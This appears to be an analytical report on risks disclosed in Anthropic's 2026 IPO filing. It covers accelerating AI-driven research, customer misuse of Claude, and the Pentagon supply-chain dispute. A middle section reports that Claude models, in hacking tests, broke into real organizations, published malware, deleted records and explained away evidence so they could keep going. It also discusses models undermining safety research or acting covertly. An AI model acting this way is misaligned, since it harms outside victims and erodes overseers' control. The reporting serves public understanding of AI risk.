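Keeping a model internal prevents it from harming customers directly but doesn't remove this danger, because the model may do more of the work that shapes later models. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2, an internal model, appeared more powerful than the company's top Mythos models. Anthropic did not plan to release it, but was not slowing development broadly. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

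### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous AI, includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe, or expect, that AI-driven research doubles the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. Speedups from hiring more people or buying more chips don't count.

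Anthropic changed its position on this threshold while investors were reading the prospectus:

- On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, on the basis of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

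One day before the last of these filings, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much it expected progress to speed up, or when.

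METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the same question with access to confidential data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's main estimate: Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. The uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3 times, which means that Anthropic makes between about sixteen months' and three years' progress in a year, measured at the earlier rate.

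Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, both commercially and for safety, but the redactions leave investors to rely on METR's judgment about one of the most important claims in the prospectus.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Four days after her article, Anthropic reached the same conclusion, at least based on what it expected.

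Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy provides for more ambitious security research, systematic assessments of alignment and further public reports, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Nor does it commit to slowing down alone. Anthropic also warns investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work, and that people may then find those processes difficult to understand and control.

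### Break-ins during security tests

The S-1 also discloses that Anthropic's models have broken into real organizations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described three cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which had occurred in January.

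All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside company. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine as part of a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
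- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated organizations' accounts, but stopped when it realized that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

In a later assessment, Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned task, working with other agents or trying to evade oversight. It did find recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task, and "biased reasoning", in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

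Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the test from various points, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed, almost without question, that it had permission to attack.

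In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude had written that it believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements alone.

The conditions were unusual, since the models had been told to hack something and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these results predict real-world behavior, and its tests before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe.

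The finding that the models had no goals of their own eases the fear that Claude is secretly working against people, but it is less reassuring about safety research. A scientist who badly wants an experiment to succeed can ruin a study without any hidden motive by explaining away every sign of failure. If a model did the same while testing a safety method, Anthropic might adopt a method that didn't work.

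METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The four do not include another incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

### What AI safety researchers have achieved

Anthropic has good reasons to use Claude for safety research despite these problems. In an experiment it published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

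People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. Still, the agents designed every experiment themselves, and at that price a company could afford many such projects.

The experiment supports using agents on problems where people already know how to measure success, because a person can then check whether a method has worked. The S-1's warning applies most to failures that nobody has identified yet, or that a capable model conceals. In those cases, an agent has no score to improve, and a person can't easily tell good research from bad. Success on one problem with a clear score is therefore little evidence that Anthropic could hand the harder research over to agents.

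### The August risk report

Anthropic gave a more reassuring account of its current models two and a half months before it published the S-1. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, considers dangers including catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It examines several routes to such harm that closely match the later warning to investors, including models that undermine safety research, insert code flaws that would help a misaligned successor, or corrupt the training data for later models.

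Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models were severely misaligned across many situations without its knowledge. It was less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, but still expected little harm from it. It also thought its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Axios attributes the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

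The report also lists ways in which these judgments could be wrong:

- The models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.
- They might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

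Mowshowitz broadly accepts the "low" rating for July's models but finds many of the arguments for it unconvincing. He objects that the analysis concentrates on deliberate harm and excludes careless code and honest mistakes, even though an AI system can damage its successors' training by accident. He also notes that Anthropic ran its hacking tests about 141,000 times with unintended internet access before it noticed, so he doubts it would quickly spot a subtler problem.

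Outside scrutiny of this part of the report was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but describe their work as "relatively lightweight" because they had only the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much better access for the section on automated research. In August Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations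 still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

The August reassurance and the October warning are consistent. The reassurance concerns catastrophic harm from models that existed in July, while the warning also covers models Anthropic has yet to build and any damage that would matter to an investor. A flaw that forced the company to withdraw a model and spend months training a replacement would be very expensive but not catastrophic. Even a low risk can need disclosing when the possible loss is enormous, as it is in the S-1's passage on existential danger.

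There is more tension over the evidence, because Anthropic's confidence in its July models rests partly on alignment tests, and it tells investors that such tests may become less reliable as models improve. It also published the "low" rating before it concluded that the break-ins reflected misalignment more than operational failure. The September assessment doesn't refute the rating, since Anthropic considers the behavior a more serious form of a known problem and found no sign of hidden goals. But an investor who read only the Risk Report would have missed both the misalignment finding and the threshold Anthropic said in November it had met.

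## Misuse by customers, criminals and governments

Anthropic also warns investors that its business would suffer if people deliberately caused harm with Claude, or "if our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse", Ortutay reports.

Most of these warnings concern things that could happen. But about six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had described many real cases, covering operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares the warnings with those cases, using the parts of the S-1 that Ortutay and Nolan describe.

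| Kind of misuse | In the S-1 | In the September misuse report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware, phishing and other hacking | Has already happened | Espionage, data theft and extortion |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Warning only | Hackers claimed they could control home car chargers |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Warning only | Blocked requests for biological research |
| Surveillance by authoritarian governments | Warning only | Cases in Mali, China and Iran |
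| Disinformation | Warning only | Fake news sites, fake accounts and state media |
| Concentration of power | Warning only | Not one of its categories |

### What people have done with Claude

In the S-1, Anthropic writes that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with the help of AI, but does not specify in that sentence whose AI they used. The September cases all involved Claude. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

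Anthropic concludes that one person can now run a campaign that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The evidence on attacks against infrastructure is weaker. Hackers who broke into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the car chargers in its customers' homes, which is less serious than an attack on a power grid.

The gap between the S-1's warnings and what Anthropic already knew is widest on surveillance. Nolan describes a general warning that authoritarian governments could use AI to build high-tech surveillance states. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) highlights cases of people linked to governments already using Claude for this. In Mali, a single consultant built a system that collects data from mobile phone operators and compiles files on individuals. In China, one office monitoring religious affairs used an AI assistant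 to replace many teams of analysts, and produces thousands of investigations a month.

These cases also make more concrete Anthropic's vaguest warning, that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". A government that needs hundreds of analysts to watch its citizens depends on those analysts' cooperation. If one office can do the same work with AI, fewer people can refuse or leak what is happening.

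The propaganda cases produced a lot of material but often reached few people. A commercial service aimed at Malaysia ran about 1,000 fake accounts and profiled voters in all 222 of the country's constituencies, but Anthropic found no evidence that the service's posts spread among real communities. A Telegram post that Claude helped write for a Russian state outlet got about 2,000 views. State media can be more dangerous than fake accounts because they already have an audience, and at least one Russian broadcaster put Claude's text on air.

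Anthropic also found people using Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, which it called a new kind of abuse. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* counts three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, and infers from context that the Yemeni group was the Houthi militia. That group worked on guided rockets and test-fired one. Anthropic believes the test failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong.

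As the rocket test shows, Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do but often has to guess what happened next. It also chose which cases to publish, and described them as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found, not as typical misuse. The cases are good evidence that criminals and governments find Claude useful, but we can't infer much from them about how common this is or how much these people would have achieved without it.

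### Hacking and biology with stronger models

The people in these cases used Anthropic's less powerful models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which are better at hacking.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Some outsiders suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

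If that estimate is right, other models would reach the same level by about November 2026, so the restriction could give defenders only a few months' head start. Anthropic itself put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The lack of known hacking cases involving Fable suggests that the safeguards help. But the misuse report covers less than three months of Fable's time on sale, and some abuse takes longer than that to discover.

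Anthropic warns in the S-1 that misuse of its AI for biological weapons "could result in even greater harm" than cyberattacks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, describes one blocked request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful.

CNA's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (2026) presents the biology cases as attempts to develop weapons, but the grant application is not enough evidence for that. Some scientists do this kind of controversial research to prepare for future outbreaks, and Anthropic did not name the researchers or institutions it had blocked. Anthropic may still have been right to refuse the request, because the results could help someone else make a weapon.

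The best experimental evidence on novices is reassuring about older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of that size can miss a modest benefit, and it doesn't show what trained scientists could do with the same help.

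The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably stronger. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons. Its higher threshold covers new ones.

The evidence on chemical weapons comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some tests where Claude operated a computer, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop such weapons. This is far from producing a working weapon, but it shows that training a model to refuse doesn't always work. Anthropic therefore also uses separate filters to block dangerous requests.

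Those filters can fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the records of what the filters had flagged. Anthropic later had Claude search the affected conversations, and Claude marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The mistake seems to have done no harm, but for a time Anthropic would not have noticed any misuse.

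### The 5% to 7% of revenue

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policies or commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The estimate covers revenue recorded before Anthropic restricted or closed their accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The amended S-1 of 2 November repeats the estimate.

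Revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion, so the estimate comes to between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion. The same share of first-half revenue, which was $16.3 billion, is between $814 million and $1.14 billion, but this range is less certain because the share may have changed during the year.

It would be a mistake to read these sums as a measure of harm. Some of the worst users pay Anthropic little or nothing:

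- An Iranian group that developed malware for spying on people inside Iran used free accounts.
- One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates ran attacks for about three weeks using a stolen key to an AI service, so the bill would have gone to the key's owner.
- A man or woman in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 300 fake news stories and 1,500 headlines, which probably cost less than $100 to generate.

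A customer can also spend a lot of money on Claude in breach of the rules without hurting anybody. A company in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude might spend millions of dollars using it to write ordinary accounting software. Even a dangerous customer may spend mostly on harmless work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing a swarm of armed drones, and the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs.

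Part of the 5% to 7% may have come from customers copying Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers of copying its models, which they can do by training their own models on Claude's answers. This kind of copying takes a very large number of requests, so even a few such customers could bring in a lot of revenue. Anthropic didn't identify the customers behind the 5% to 7%, so outsiders can't tell how much came from copying, sales in forbidden countries or crime.

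The estimate also leaves out violations that Anthropic hasn't found, so it could rise just because detection improves. Later estimates will also count somewhat different conduct, because Anthropic has changed its rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported on a new usage policy on 12 November. Anthropic banned networks of fake websites meant to influence search results and AI answers, but dropped its blanket ban on political campaigns using Claude to target individual voters.

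### What enforcement costs

Anthropic expanded its systems for finding and restricting rule-breakers in August and September 2026, and expects the share of its revenue that comes from rule-breakers to shrink. It warns that this could slow growth and make results less predictable. Some of them will return under new accounts, so Anthropic may lose the same revenue more than once.

At the third quarter's pace, 5% to 7% of revenue is $850 million to $1.19 billion a quarter. Anthropic probably won't lose all of it, since some customers will change what they do and stay. It would also save the cost of serving those who leave. In the third quarter, when it was renting extra computing capacity at high prices, it could have used the freed capacity for other customers.

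The accounts may already include some of the cost, because the stricter enforcement began in the quarter when growth slowed. But enforcement can't explain much of the slowdown. Cutting off 7% of sales for two of the three months would have reduced the quarter's revenue by less than 5%, while growth fell from 144% to 47%.

Other safeguards cost Anthropic sales that are not counted in the 5% to 7%. It could have earned more from Mythos Preview in April by selling it to everyone. A security firm whose legitimate question goes to a weaker model may take its business to a competitor. Weaker safeguards would lose fewer of these customers but block fewer dangerous requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian group's openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the group disguised what it was doing. Catching more disguised requests usually means refusing more innocent ones.

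A serious failure could be far more expensive. It could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Suppose safeguards cost Anthropic 1% of its sales, or about $680 million a year at the third-quarter pace, and one disaster would cost it $30 billion. The safeguards would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a disaster by about 2.3 percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of about 0.7 points would be enough.

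Nobody can measure such small changes in the chance of something that has never happened, while the lost sales show up in the next quarter's results. This could make a listed company spend too little on safeguards, particularly since victims would bear much of the damage from an attack, not shareholders. Anthropic acknowledges in the S-1 that commercial goals and competitive pressure influence its safety decisions. As a public benefit corporation, it can give weight to harm that shareholders don't bear, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much the company is willing to pay for safety.

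Banning a customer doesn't always stop the harm either. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defenses, with targets in Taiwan, was also running another AI model on their own network. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. A ban may only delay users like these. Safeguards on Anthropic's strongest models can achieve more, because a banned user may have nothing as good to switch to for at least a few months.

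## The conflict with the Trump administration and the Pentagon

In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. By the time it published its S-1, Anthropic had won one court case over these measures and lost another.

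### From a contract dispute to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard Anthropic's case, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military more freedom than ordinary customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but its terms always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

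In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told officials by email that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold far more location records than its staff could read, and a model could turn them into a file on every person.

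Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied wanting either use. He called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and rejected autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was the Pentagon's position, Anthropic's restrictions would have had little effect on the military in the short run. The larger disagreement was over who sets the limits. The Pentagon wanted to be bound only by the law, including any later changes to it, while Anthropic wanted a limit that the government couldn't change alone.

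On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump posted his order, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase out its products. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred every company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

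The formal notice arrived on 4 March. On the same day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, sent Amodei a new draft and wrote that "we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic went to court in both California and Washington:

- On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and one designation.
- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes its reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in an active military conflict.
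- On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.
- On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one.
- On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to hear that case again.

### The government's case

Michael wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation. He argued that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested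 that there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

In the litigation, the government first raised the concern that Anthropic could shut down its models remotely. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the military has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic could train the next version to refuse some tasks, and that the Pentagon might not notice until it needed those tasks done.

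Two of the three judges in Washington accepted this version. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once kept it from doing tasks for government users. The Pentagon could not avoid the problem by keeping an old model, because it needs systems that improve.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander does need to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and an honest supplier can create that uncertainty as easily as a hostile one.

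### Anthropic's case

Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon can choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company says the government went much further to punish it for disagreeing in public.

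The posts by Trump and Hegseth are the strongest evidence for this. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" before the department had made any formal finding of risk. Michael's memorandum three days later listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the danger had grown.

The government's other actions are also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and the Pentagon had given the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In April, after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had begun to use it, according to press reports. Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

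Her reasoning is also a reply to much of the argument about future versions. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before they use it, and many other software suppliers could also slip an unwanted function into an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. Its remaining claim, that it could not trust Anthropic, rested heavily on the company's public statements.

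### How two courts reached different results

The Pentagon used two laws, and Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit to review designations under one of them. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that this court, as an appeals court, generally could not hear Anthropic's other claims first, so Anthropic had to sue twice. Lawfare found no earlier court decisions interpreting either law and no American company known to have received such a designation before.

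| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the company beforehand | None | Yes, unless national security is too urgent |
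| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld it, 2–1 |

Judge Lin had to decide whether Anthropic might act as an adversary under the first law. She held that asking questions or insisting on contract terms doesn't make a supplier an adversary. Judge Katsas held that motives don't matter under the second law, whose definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report on the ruling. He had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the first law's narrower definition.

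Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. On her reading, it does not cover a company that openly enforces restrictions in its contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest a different kind of threat.

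The difference between the two laws only partly explains why the courts disagreed. Both laws require the secretary to conclude that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judge Lin found no sign that Hegseth had considered any, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted that a "clean break" would avoid the delay of examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

The courts also disagreed about free speech, though they applied the same constitutional rule to largely the same events. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but attributed the exclusion to its refusal of a contract term. Anthropic refused the term and publicly explained why at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Judge Lin was also reviewing Trump's order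 and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, both issued in posts whose insults make retaliation easier to see.

Anthropic makes four main arguments for a rehearing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company argues that the majority's reading of the law gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the required notice without a real emergency, that this denied the company due process, and that the court overlooked evidence of retaliation. The majority had held that any mistake over notice was harmless because Anthropic received the government's reasons on 19 March and contested them unsuccessfully. Anthropic understandably disputes that reasoning, since an official who has already announced that his decision "is final" may be less open to persuasion than one who has yet to decide.

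Full appeals courts grant few requests for rehearing, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that this one will probably succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. A rehearing wouldn't by itself lift the designation, which the court refused to suspend in April.

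### What the surviving designation covers

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision doesn't revive Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, both of which Judge Lin blocked.

An aircraft maker might use Claude to write software for both fighter jets and civilian airliners. Hegseth's original post would have required it to stop using Claude entirely. The surviving designation allows it to keep using Claude for the airliners, but it has to prove that no Claude-written code is in the fighters. That may be hard if the same engineers work on both, so dropping Claude entirely could be cheaper.

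Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider doing that, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade group, also warned of greater uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its criticism is unsurprising because it had supported Anthropic in court, but its members include Anthropic's competitors, which might have gained from the company's exclusion.

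### How much revenue is at stake

Direct sales to the Pentagon matter little to Anthropic. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.15% of annual revenue at the third-quarter 2026 pace. Sales to defense contractors matter much more. Anthropic told Judge Lin that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

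If sales hold at October's pace, Anthropic's revenue for 2026 will be about $53 billion. Losing $2 billion would cut that by about 4%, and losing $5 billion by about 9%. A fast-growing company could manage either loss, but Anthropic is close to breaking even, and its computing contracts make it hard to cut costs quickly.

That estimate is probably too high for the designation that remains, because it also assumed that federal agencies and defense contractors would stop all business with Anthropic. Anthropic also had a reason to estimate high, since it was trying to show a court how badly it would suffer, although the government did not rebut the figure. The cost would rise if contractors also dropped Claude from civilian work to avoid having to keep that work separate from their defense work.

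### The political warnings in the S-1

Anthropic tells investors that political backlash could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". According to Nolan, it also says the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends, and that customers could delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra contractual protection.

Customers had started to worry before Judge Lin's first order. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, many of them afraid of being associated with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons. Extra protection for customers might include a right to cancel without penalty if the government bans Claude, or a promise that Anthropic will pay for moving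 to another model. Either would make a signed contract less valuable to Anthropic, even if the government never imposed a ban.

The accounts show little clear sign of the harm. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and the government pointed in court to the company's rising valuation. Judge Lin replied that her temporary order had restored normal business, so the figures don't show what would have happened if the measures had stayed in force. They do suggest that the public dispute alone did not drive away many customers, since businesses still knew about it after the order.

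Maria Curi of Axios noted on the day of the filing that the S-1 does not name Trump. Investors could hardly miss whom the warning concerns, but naming him would have helped them judge how long the dispute might last. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a later president could drop the dispute, whereas some of Anthropic's computing contracts run into the 2030s and beyond. But if the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law stands, later secretaries will have the same power.

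Anthropic also warns that the government could nationalize it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a milder step in that direction, because the government would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude but left shareholders owning the company. The Constitution requires fair compensation for property that the government takes, so shareholders probably wouldn't lose everything in a nationalization, but they could spend years arguing over the price.

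A president would also need legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it. Congress would be most likely to grant such a power if AI became as important to national security as Anthropic expects. The shares might also be worth the most then, so nationalization could take away part of the gain that attracts investors.

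### The Federal Trade Commission

Anthropic faces a separate inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

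Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

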